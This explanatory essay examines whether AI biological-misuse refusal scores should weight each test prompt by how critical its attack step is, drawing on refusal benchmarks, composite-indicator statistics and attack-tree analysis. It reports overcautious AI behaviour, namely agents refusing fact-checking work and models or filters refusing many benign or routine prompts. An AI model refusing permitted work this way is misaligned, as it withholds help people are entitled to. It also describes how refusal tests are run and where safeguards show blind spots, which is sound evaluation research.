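# Weighting biological misuse safeguard scores by how critical each blocked step is to an attack

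## What a safeguard score measures and what weighting would change

A safeguard score is the share of dangerous requests that an AI system refuses. In biology, the main danger is that someone makes and uses a biological weapon, and the systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers publish these scores in the system cards or model cards they release with a model, and outside groups publish their own. Testers usually put a fixed set of dangerous questions to the model and divide the number of refusals by the number of questions, so every question counts equally.

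Some steps of an attack, however, are routine, while others are so hard that most people who try them fail, so an answer about one step may matter far more than an answer about another. This raises the question of whether a test prompt should count for more when an attacker depends more on the step it helps with.

In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) conclude that the field has no agreed way to judge whether biology safeguards work or to compare them across models. They want developers to report results on shared tests for each category of biological risk, and how often safeguards block harmless prompts.

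### The safeguards behind the score

A safeguard is a measure that stops a deployed model from helping with misuse. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists many safeguards. Two of them, refusal training and filters, account for most of what a refusal score measures. In refusal training, developers show the model examples of requests to decline, or reward it for declining them, until it declines without being told to. This changes the model's behaviour but not its knowledge, so further training can undo it. Filters are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer and block what they flag. They catch things that refusal training misses, but they may also block a lot of legitimate science.

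Developers can also add safeguards outside the conversation. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, though much of that material helps a model assist with vaccine work. Or they can restrict some abilities to users whose identity they have checked.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 filters requests using classifiers, small AI systems that detect requests in restricted areas of biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a classifier flags a request, it is sent to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, which answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifiers and cut these diversions by about 85%. The classifiers still block some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

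Blocking a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and it also affects people who are not biologists. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity testing. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he went back to checking by hand.

### How a refusal test runs

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, gives the fullest published account of the procedure. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the set only by consensus. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless.

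The testers send each prompt as a single message, with no follow-up or tools. If a filter blocks the exchange, they record a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models read the reply and vote on whether it contains the specific information requested. A reply counts as an answer if it gives even part of that information, however many warnings it includes, and as a refusal if it gives only general or related information. The three models agreed about 96% of the time. Because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, the testers run each prompt ten times and average the results.

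Each mark is a yes or a no and doesn't reflect whether an answer was correct, complete or usable. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the share of dangerous prompts answered as an upper bound on the information a user could get, not as a measure of real-world help. This bound applies only to the sort of question they asked. They did not test long conversations, languages other than English, or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard), any of which a determined user might try.

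Other testers publish similar scores. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports the share of harmful queries that the model answered, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of adversarial prompts, including biological ones, on which the model refused to give unsafe help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the harm.

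These figures are hard to compare because the testers do not all test the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the evaluations just mentioned without the filters that protect the product in ordinary use, whereas SecureBio counts a filter's block as a refusal. Smaller differences in setup also matter. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% with no standing instructions from Anthropic and 99.53% with the instructions it receives on Anthropic's consumer site. Scores also change after release. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, while its refusals changed from replies written by the model to blocks by an outer filter. A score therefore describes one configuration of one product on one date, whatever weights are used.

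### What a model can do and what it will answer

Refusal tests are easy to confuse with capability tests, which measure how well a model performs biological tasks when safeguards don't restrict it. The Frontier Model Forum, in a separate taxonomy of biology tests, notes that testers run many capability tests after a model is trained but before its safeguards are added. Refusals lowered Fable 5.1's results on several biology tests, so Anthropic took some scores for these tests from an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. On one set of virology questions, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. This result measures the model's ability but doesn't show whether a member of the public who typed in the same questions would get a reply.

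*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A capability test on the bare model gives the same result for both products, but a refusal test can give very different results for each.

Other studies test people to measure a model's uplift, the increase in a user's chance of success over what other sources would give. Researchers give one group the model and another group ordinary resources such as internet search, set both the same task, and compare the results.

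The dispute over weighting concerns only refusal tests, but capability tests and uplift studies are among the few sources of evidence for what the weights should be. For example, a refusal protects very little if the model would have got the answer wrong anyway.

### From marks to a score

Suppose a test has $N$ dangerous prompts, numbered from 1 to $N$. Let $r_i$ be the mark on prompt $i$: 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered, or the fraction of refusals if the testers ran the prompt several times. The plain average, which is the ordinary refusal rate, is

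$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

For a weighted average, the testers also give each prompt a weight $w_i$, a number that is zero or more and says how much the prompt should count. The weighted refusal rate is

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i}$$

Here $\sum$ means "add up over all the prompts". If all the weights are equal they cancel, and $R_w$ is the same as $R$.

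Weighting can reverse the ranking of two models even when their behavior stays the same. In an invented example, a test has 100 prompts, of which 90 concern easy steps and 10 concern a hard one. Model X refuses all of the 90 and none of the 10. Model Y refuses 70 of the 90 and all of the 10. By the plain average, X scores 90% and Y scores 80%. If each prompt about the hard step counts nine times as much as any other, the weights add up to 180, so X scores 90/180, or 50%, and Y scores 160/180, or about 89%.

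Weights do not always matter this much. The gap between the two scores is

$$R_w - R = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, r)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight and $\mathrm{Cov}(w, r)$ is the covariance of weights and marks, a number that is positive when the model refuses heavy prompts more often than light ones and negative when it refuses them less often. A model whose refusals have no relation to the weights gets the same score either way. So the choice of formula makes a difference only where a model's failures bunch together on prompts that are unusually heavy or unusually light.

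A plain average also weights the steps. It counts each prompt equally, so a step with thirty prompts counts three times as much as a step with ten. Whoever decides how many prompts to write about each step therefore sets the weights, perhaps without meaning to. The same thing happens across subjects when a developer averages over many kinds of harm. On Anthropic's single-turn test, which covers 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Opus 5, and most of the gap came from prompts about illegal drugs. The total alone doesn't show whether the model's handling of biology changed.

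Neither formula penalises over-refusal. A model that refuses everything scores 100% under any set of weights, so testers need harmless prompts as well. In late October 2026, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of dangerous prompts but answered only 37.3% of harmless ones. A week later, the model answered 56.7% of the harmless prompts, and its refusal score had barely changed.

### Four things that "critical" can mean

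Anyone who wants to weight prompts by how critical a step is must first define "critical", which people use in at least four different senses. To see how these differ, suppose a burglar has to reach a house, get through the door and open a safe, with chances of success of 99%, 50% and 4% respectively. The chance of succeeding at all three is the product, about 2%.

Reaching the house is a *necessary* step, since every route to the goal includes it. It is also easy, so perfect directions would raise the burglar's overall chance only from 1.98% to 2%. A chatbot that refused to give directions would stop nobody, because the burglar can get there without them. A refusal that "blocks a step" removes only the model's help with that step and does not close off the step itself.

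Opening the safe is a *bottleneck*, a step at which the attacker is likely to fail without help. Perfect help with this step would raise the burglar's overall chance of success from about 2% to nearly 50%. But the step may not be necessary, because the burglar might be able to carry the safe away and cut it open elsewhere. Security engineers map these alternative routes in an attack tree, a diagram that shows which steps an attacker must complete and which are alternatives.

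*Severity* is how much harm a piece of information could cause, regardless of where it fits in the plan. Giving away a code that opens every flat in a tower block is worse than giving away a code that opens only one, even though both help with the same step, getting through a door.

*Uplift* depends on what the attacker already has. If a burglar owns the manual for a safe but still cannot open it, a model that can only repeat the manual adds nothing, even though its answer concerns the bottleneck.

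Developers' documents use more than one of these senses. The biology thresholds in their safety frameworks are mostly based on uplift. In the Frontier Model Forum's summary, they depend on whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise "compared to other available resources". Anthropic's expert testers rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The Anthropic document that describes this scale also describes weapons development as a long process with many bottlenecks.

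For weighting, *criticality* means how much the attacker's chance of success depends on one step. In the burglary example, the safe is far more critical than the street. Criticality in this sense is closest to the idea of a bottleneck, and weights based on severity instead could give the same set of marks a quite different score.

### Three positions and what divides them

The first position, equal weighting, is that every prompt should count the same, because a plain average is easy to reproduce and requires no contested judgement about how attacks succeed or fail. The second, weighting by criticality, is that a prompt should count according to how much an attacker depends on the step it helps with, because people read the score as a sign of risk. The third is that no decision should rest on a single average, because good results on many prompts can hide a disastrous result on a few. Supporters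 of the third position would set a separate minimum score for each risk tier (a class of prompts of similar severity) or ask the developer for a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is below a stated level).

The disagreement is partly about whether past weapons programmes failed at the same few steps or at different ones each time, and whether help from AI leaves the same steps hard or moves the difficulty elsewhere. It is also unclear whether experts who set weights independently would agree closely enough for the weighted score to be meaningful. Publishing the weights could show attackers which steps matter most, and could tempt developers to concentrate on the most heavily weighted prompts and neglect the rest.

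People have a strong reason to want weights if they believe that the bottlenecks are few, stable and well understood. Someone who thinks bottlenecks exist but doubts that anyone can locate them has reason to keep the plain average, or to replace it with a required minimum in every tier.

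## The case for counting every prompt equally

Anyone who doubts that experts can tell which steps matter most can simply count every prompt equally. Most developers and outside testers already do this, and it has advantages even if some steps are far more critical than others.

Anyone who has the marks can compute the same plain average. To check a weighted average, a reader also needs the weights, and will want to know who set them, when, and on what evidence. Weights may change as people learn more about threats, and a model's score would then change even though its behaviour had not. This matters for groups like SecureBio, which repeatedly runs the same prompts on the same models to find out when developers change their safeguards.

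Equal weights also spare testers an argument they may be unable to settle. Economists have had this argument about composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number. *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (Sharpe and Andrews, 2012) discusses an index of economic well-being built from consumption, wealth, equality and economic security. The index moved to equal weights after critics said it was biased against sustainability. Sharpe and Andrews add that every weighting scheme has shortcomings, so the move ended a dispute without showing that the four components matter equally.

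Unequal weights have a statistical cost as well. Treat the prompts as a sample of all the questions an attacker might ask, and suppose that the marks vary independently and to the same degree. A weighted score is then only as precise as a plain average over a smaller number of prompts:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $N$. In the earlier example of models X and Y, 90 prompts had a weight of 1 and ten had a weight of 9, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $180^2/900$, or 36. The testers wrote 100 prompts, but their score is only as precise as one from 36 equally weighted prompts. They could make up the loss by writing more prompts about the hard step, but one badly worded prompt among the ten would still distort the score nine times as much as one among the 90.

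### Why equal weights often predict well

A stronger argument, from psychology, is that ignoring real differences in importance may reduce accuracy very little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed attempts to predict an outcome from several measurements, such as a student's grades from test scores and earlier marks. One method multiplies each measurement by a weight fitted to past cases and adds the results. A cruder method puts all the measurements on a common scale and adds them with equal weights.

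The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for each method, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of psychology graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

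Equal weights predicted better than the human judges in every comparison, and better than fitted weights for two of the three outcomes. Fitted weights were clearly better only in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients for 11 measurements. Dawes says it can take 15 or 20 observed cases per measurement before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. With fewer cases, fitting picks up chance patterns in the data.

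Part of the explanation is that errors in separate measurements tend to cancel. Suppose there are $M$ measurements on a common scale. Let $a$ be their average correlation with the outcome and $b$ their average correlation with one another. The correlation between their plain average and the outcome is

$$\rho = \frac{M a}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\,b}}$$

With ten measurements, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, this comes to 0.57, nearly twice what a typical single measurement achieves.

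Different weighted sums of the same measurements also usually resemble each other. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate at 0.80, even though one gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$ and the other does the reverse. If $X$ and $Y$ correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. If they correlate at −0.5, it falls to 0.50. The choice of weights therefore matters little when the measurements rise and fall together, and a great deal when one tends to rise as the other falls.

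Dawes also recommends simple weights where nobody can measure the outcome, as with refusal tests. No one can observe how many attackers each of 50 models helped to succeed, so any weights would have to come from judgement. Even if someone could observe this, fitting a separate weight to each of the 398 dangerous prompts in BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, would take some 6,000 to 8,000 outcomes by the rule of 15 or 20 outcomes per weight.

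In one of his examples, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet in 1974, and policymakers could not agree how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers suggested weighting the three equally and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets. The researchers found one that stopped people more effectively than the bullet in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. Equal weights worked here partly because the new bullet was better than the old one on all three criteria. Similarly, an AI model that refuses more than another on every step will score higher under any set of weights.

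### BioTIER's results

Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER on 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. The refusal score, a plain average over the 398 dangerous prompts, ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Eight of Anthropic's Claude models scored above 90%. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 generation and xAI's Grok models came next, at roughly 65% to 80%. The highest-scoring open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) was OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, at 47.1%. Protection also varied among models from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scored only 41.1%.

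Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that refused dangerous prompts most often, answered the fewest harmless ones, 76.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Most of the harmless prompts these two refused were about topics close to dangerous ones.

When Marshall and colleagues re-ran four models in July, three of the scores changed. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. On the harmless prompts, no model's score changed by more than about two points.

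In November 2026, SecureBio reported another fall, in Grok 4.7's refusal score, from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. The model also answered slightly more harmless prompts. SecureBio traced this change to the filters around the model, as it did the jump described earlier in how many harmless prompts Claude Opus 5.5 answered. Most of the other models it tracks held steady.

A refusal score can move by 28 points within weeks, which helps the case for equal weights, because someone comparing two models should probably worry more about when each was tested than about how the prompts were weighted. But a gap that persists in every run is a different problem from a change over time, and repeating the test doesn't remove it.

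### Whether refusal scores meet the conditions

Equal weights predict well only under certain conditions. Each measurement must have a known direction, so that a higher value is better (or at least no worse) whatever the other values are. The measurements need a common scale, and they should not be negatively correlated. If refusal scores fail these conditions, Dawes's results do not apply to them.

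If a model gives less help with one dangerous step, the attacker's chance of success may stay the same, but it shouldn't rise. Refusing a harmless prompt, however, makes the model less useful. A tester who averages refusals across both kinds of prompt and calls a high score safe is counting harmless refusals in the model's favor when they should count against it.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) show in *RefusalBench* how much this can distort a ranking. Their test has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein-design work and differ mainly in the target protein, which is benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for research but also open to misuse). They ran each prompt five times on 19 models in May 2026. To measure how well a model distinguishes dual-use from benign prompts, they used Youden's J, which is the model's refusal rate on dual-use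 prompts minus its refusal rate on benign ones. A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often.

Another 15 prompts have openly harmful aims and no legitimate framing, so any well-protected model should refuse them. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Youden's J | Openly harmful refused |
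|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refuses benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 has the highest J but ranks seventh by overall rate. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt. The overall rate rose by 16 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, mostly because the newer model refused more than twice as many benign prompts.

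Weidener and colleagues conclude that the overall refusal rate is a misleading guide to safety, and on their data it is. But that doesn't mean testers need criticality weights. J subtracts one plain average from another, and each average counts all its prompts equally. This fits the advice Dawes quotes from his earlier work, to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". BioTIER avoids the problem with the overall rate by reporting refusals of dangerous prompts and answers to harmless ones as separate scores.

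J also depends on which prompts the tester calls dangerous. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse them. Replacing them with the 15 openly harmful prompts raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's J from 0.13 to 0.92 and lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.38 to 0.06. Choosing the prompts is itself a judgement about risk, and it can change the ranking more than moderate differences in weight.

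Yes-or-no marks also can't distinguish hedged, incomplete help from full help. Equal weighting doesn't cause or fix this problem. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave hedged, incomplete help on at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such help on 64.3%.

Refusal scores satisfy the correlation condition well. In BioTIER, stricter models tend to refuse nearly everything that more permissive models refuse, plus more. Marshall and colleagues found that a single factor, how readily a model refuses, accounted for 61% of the variation in refusal patterns across all 542 prompts. A further 10% reflected whether a model refuses conceptual questions as well as practical ones, as Anthropic's models more often do. Two Grok models were exceptions, refusing a noticeably different selection of prompts from models with similar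 scores. But for most pairs of models, a moderate change in weights would probably not change which one scores higher.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) offers a less comfortable explanation for this kind of agreement. The study tested AI agents that can read files and use tools on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, and the two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across combinations.

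Most of these refusals came from the developers' filters before the agent began reasoning about the task. Filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues infer that refusals depend mostly on wording. Their 16 combinations involve only ten models from four developers, so the correlation may partly reflect a few shared filters. The tasks were also built to be deceptive, unlike many questions in an ordinary refusal test. Still, if a score mainly measures how easily certain words trigger a filter, the ranking will stay stable under almost any weights and may be a poor measure of protection.

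Differences in scale are less of a problem, since every mark runs from 0 to 1. But some prompts separate the models more than others. All 52 models refused the same ten of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts in at least seven of ten runs. These prompts add almost the same amount to every model's score, so they have almost no effect on the ranking. The same is true of a shared failing, where nearly every model answers a dangerous prompt. A plain average therefore ranks models mostly by the prompts they handle differently.

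Dawes was also defending equal weights as a way to rank options. He measured success by correlation, which reflects how well scores put cases in the right order, and he argued that most social decisions involve picking the best of several options. A developer considering whether to release a model has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. A correct ranking does not settle that, because all of the ranked models may be safe, or none of them.

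Finally, equal weights do badly when one measurement matters far more than the rest. If an outcome depends entirely on one of ten uncorrelated measurements, the plain average of the ten correlates with it at only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. In a real case Dawes mentions, loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and got 74% right on average. Fitted models got about 78% right on the same kind of task, and the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, got 80% right. Dawes presents this as support for simple methods, but the most accurate one put all its weight on one measurement. If most attackers fail at the same step, a plain average over every step gives that step too little weight.

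### The weights already in a plain average

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, though supporters sometimes present it as a way to avoid choosing. For example, as noted earlier, counting every prompt equally gives more weight to groups with more prompts. The handbook adds that equal weights can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters.

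Of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts, 249 belong to the tier for the narrowest and most dangerous topics. The other 149 cover dual-use research, which the test's makers would open to verified researchers. With every prompt counted equally, a model that refused only the prompts in the more dangerous tier would score 63% for refusal, and a model that refused only the dual-use prompts would score 37%. Averaging the two tiers' scores would give both models 50%.

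The 63% favours the more dangerous tier, which may suit someone who cares most about severity. But it follows from how many prompts the specialists wrote, and Marshall and colleagues don't offer it as an estimate of how much more that tier matters. Prompt counts also set the weights within the tiers, which BioTIER divides into themes. The largest theme among the dangerous prompts has more than six times as many prompts as the smallest, so it counts more than six times as much.

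SORRY-Bench, first released in 2024 by Xie and colleagues, has ten requests for each of 44 unsafe topics and reports the share that a model fulfilled. Because the topics are the same size, each has equal influence on the score. HarmBench, released the same year by Mazeika and colleagues, reports the share of harmful behaviours that an attack method drew from a model, counting each behaviour once. Its categories differ in size, so the larger ones have more influence on the total. Neither refusal test adjusts its main score for how much harm a request could do or how much an attacker would depend on the answer.

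Testers could equalise the groups, as SORRY-Bench does, but they would first have to choose the groups. Weighting each prompt, each theme or each tier equally gives three different scoring rules, and any of them could be described as equal treatment. Near-duplicate prompts raise a similar problem. The OECD warns that including two items that measure the same thing gives it double weight, but it also warns against removing items just because they are correlated, since they may capture different things.

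The best reply is that these implicit weights are at least easy to see. If test developers publish the size of each group, anyone can work out how much that group counts without knowing how a panel of experts reached its view. If they also publish results by group, anyone can try a different weighting rule. The OECD similarly recommends that developers of any composite indicator state their choices openly, recompute the results under other plausible weights, and show how much the rankings change. If a ranking holds up under those other weights, readers don't need to agree on the weights to accept it.

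### When good results offset bad ones

A plain average also lets a good result on one prompt make up for a bad result on another, which the OECD handbook calls compensability. The handbook explains that the weights in an average set how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another. With equal weights, one extra refusal on any prompt exactly cancels one extra answer on any other.

Counting every prompt equally is reasonable for some purposes. A student who is weak in one subject and strong in another may well deserve a middling grade. But if a model gives an attacker vital help with a step they can't manage alone, its refusals on steps they can already manage don't undo the harm.

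Some formulas let strong steps compensate less for weak ones. Suppose a model refuses 99% of prompts on each of nine steps and 10% on a tenth, and each step has the same number of prompts. The plain average is about 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten rates and takes the tenth root, is about 79%. The weak step lowers it more, but the nine strong steps still make up for much of the failure. Testers can prevent this entirely only by giving up averages, for example by setting a minimum refusal rate for each step.

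BioTIER provides the strongest evidence that this matters in practice. Its four best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, refused between 94% and 96% of dangerous prompts. For each model, between 42% and 45% of the prompts it wrongly answered came from a single theme. Most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues withheld the theme's name for safety, in line with SecureBio's published principle of withholding material it considers hazardous.

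Nearly half the mistakes were in one theme, but a reader who saw only the four overall scores of around 95% would expect a few scattered mistakes. Chance is a poor explanation for this clustering, because models from ten developers failed on the same theme. By the covariance formula, the clustering is also what allows weights to change a score.

But the result doesn't show that the theme is critical. BioTIER sorts prompts by subject and by how dangerous the information is, but it doesn't measure how likely attackers are to fail without help. The theme might concern something attackers can already do, or information that's easy to find elsewhere. The answers may also have been wrong or useless, which the marks don't record.

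The refusal data also don't show whether developers overlooked the theme or chose to allow it. Marshall and colleagues call it a blind spot, and they may well be right, since specialists had to agree on every prompt before it entered the test. But some developers may have considered the subject and decided that it was safe enough to discuss or too useful to block.

If the theme were not critical at all, criticality weights would raise these models' scores. A model at 95% would rise to about 97% with the theme left out. If the theme were highly critical, the same model's score could fall a long way. BioTIER therefore shows that weights could matter for the best-protected models, but not whether they would raise or lower the scores.

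There is a limit to how far a score can fall. In the worst case, every failure lands on a prompt with the largest weight, $w_{\max}$. The weighted score therefore satisfies

$$R_w \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{w_{\max}}{\bar{w}}\,(1 - R)$$

The choice of weights matters less as refusal scores approach 100%. If no prompt counts more than ten times the average, weighting could lower a model's score from an unweighted 95% to 50% at worst, but from 99% only to 90%.

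Claude Opus 5.5 is already in that range. At about 99%, it answers roughly four of the 398 dangerous prompts in each run of the test, compared with about 20 for a model at 95%. Any gap in the theme must therefore be smaller than it was in the earlier Claude models, but SecureBio's November report gives only overall scores, so it's unclear whether any of the gap remains. The formula is much less reassuring for Grok 4.7, which scores about 80%. If the heaviest prompts count five times the average, the formula does not rule out a weighted score of zero.

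## The case for weighting prompts by how critical the step is

Supporters of criticality weights want a safeguard score to show whether the dangerous prompts a model answers concern steps that attackers can already manage or steps that would otherwise stop them.

Such a score needs a description of what the attacker has to do, a rule for how the steps combine, and a number for each step. Security and reliability engineers already have methods for all three, developed for things like safes, software and machinery. Some of these methods transfer to chatbots better than others.

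### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains how to map the ways of attacking a system, using a safe as an example. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the diagram, with four ways to achieve it below: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it will open easily later. Some of these branch again. An attacker can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, for example by eavesdropping.

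Most points in this tree are OR nodes, where one successful branch is enough. Eavesdropping is an AND node, where both branches must succeed, because the attacker has to get the owner to say the combination and also overhear it.

An analyst assigns a value to each step at the bottom of the tree, then passes the values up to the goal. The rule for combining them depends on the kind of value.

| Value | At an OR node | At an AND node |
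|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack is possible | Possible if any branch is | Possible only if every branch is |
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Lowest cost among the branches | Sum of the branches |
| Least skill that will do | Lowest among the branches | Highest among the branches |
| Chance of success | 1 minus the chance that every branch fails | Product of the branches |

The last row is based on the assumptions that the attacker tries every alternative and that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another.

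Schneier also uses the tree to test defences. In his invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, bribery costs $60,000 more. But the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, because the attacker can hire someone to make threats for $60,000 instead.

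His other main example is PGP, a program that encrypts email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but Schneier's tree included many easier ways to read a message, such as recording what the victim types. Longer keys strengthened the defence against a step that attackers had little reason to attempt, yet they would still have raised a score that counted every defence equally. Critics make much the same complaint about a plain refusal rate.

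Schneier cautions that the important parts of the tree depend on the attacker. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks, for example, while bored students seldom resort to bribery. He adds that analysts can overlook an attack and that the tree's values change as attacks get easier.

### Which sets of steps are enough

Two analysts can draw different attack trees for the same danger. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) deals with this by treating a tree as a list of possible attacks, each a collection of bottom-level steps. Two trees that produce the same list are equivalent. One list in the paper has three ways into a building: steal a key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. Opening the door is part of all three, so it is necessary, while the other steps are alternatives to one another.

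Each of these attacks fails if the attacker leaves out any one step. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, call such an attack a minimal attack. Reliability engineers have an equivalent idea, the *minimal cut set*, which comes from fault trees, an older relative of attack trees. In a fault tree, the top event is usually a system failure, and the basic events at the bottom are failures of the system's parts. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page in a software company's manual, defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event would mean it was no longer a cut set. In an attack tree, the top event is the attacker's success, so the minimal cut sets are the minimal attacks.

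Mauw and Oostdijk show that values can be passed up a tree only if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication does over addition in $x(y+z) = xy + xz$. The cost of defending against every attack fails this condition. A defender can stop a single attack by blocking whichever of its steps is cheapest to block, and it seems natural to add these costs up over all the attacks.

Suppose that in the building example it costs 5 to secure the door and 3 to prevent each of the other steps. A defender who chooses the cheapest step to block in each of the three attacks separately pays 9 in total, but securing the door stops all three for 5. Blocking a step that many attacks share can therefore be worth more than it appears when each attack is considered alone.

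Shared steps can also distort the calculation of an attacker's costs. Budde and Stoelinga give a small tree in which the goal needs (a or b) and also (b or c), where the three steps cost 3, 1 and 4. Adding the lowest cost from each pair gives 2 because it counts b twice, but the attacker only has to do b once, at a cost of 1. The same mistake could arise in scoring refusals if one answer helps with several steps and an analyst counts that help several times.

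### Putting a number on criticality

An importance measure can show how much the outcome depends on each part of the tree. *Importance of Basic Events*, by Haugen and Rausand, covers half a dozen such measures. It suggests that an event's importance should depend on its position in the tree, its probability, and perhaps how uncertain that probability is.

Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed one of these measures in 1969. Let $P$ be the attacker's chance of reaching the goal and $p_i$ the chance of succeeding at step $i$. Birnbaum's measure is then

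$$I^{B}_i = \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i} = P(\text{step } i \text{ certain}) - P(\text{step } i \text{ impossible})$$

This is how much the attacker's chance of success would rise if step $i$ went from impossible to certain while every other step stayed the same. Rausand shows in *Component Importance* that it is also the probability that the other steps turn out so that the attack succeeds if step $i$ succeeds and fails if step $i$ fails.

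In a chain of necessary steps, $P$ is the product of the steps' chances of success, so Birnbaum's measure for a step is $P/p_i$. The hardest step therefore has the highest value, and a step with a 2% chance of success counts 45 times as much as one with a 90% chance. This is the simplest mathematical argument for criticality weights. But where two steps are alternatives, the easier one has the higher value.

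The *Fussell-Vesely* measure is the probability that the attacker completed at least one minimal attack containing step $i$, given that the attacker reached the goal:

$$I^{FV}_i = \Pr(\text{a minimal attack containing } i \text{ is complete} \mid \text{goal reached})$$

*A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) describes the Fussell-Vesely measure as the most commonly used importance measure in fault trees. Every necessary step scores 1, whether hard or trivial, because no attack succeeds without it.

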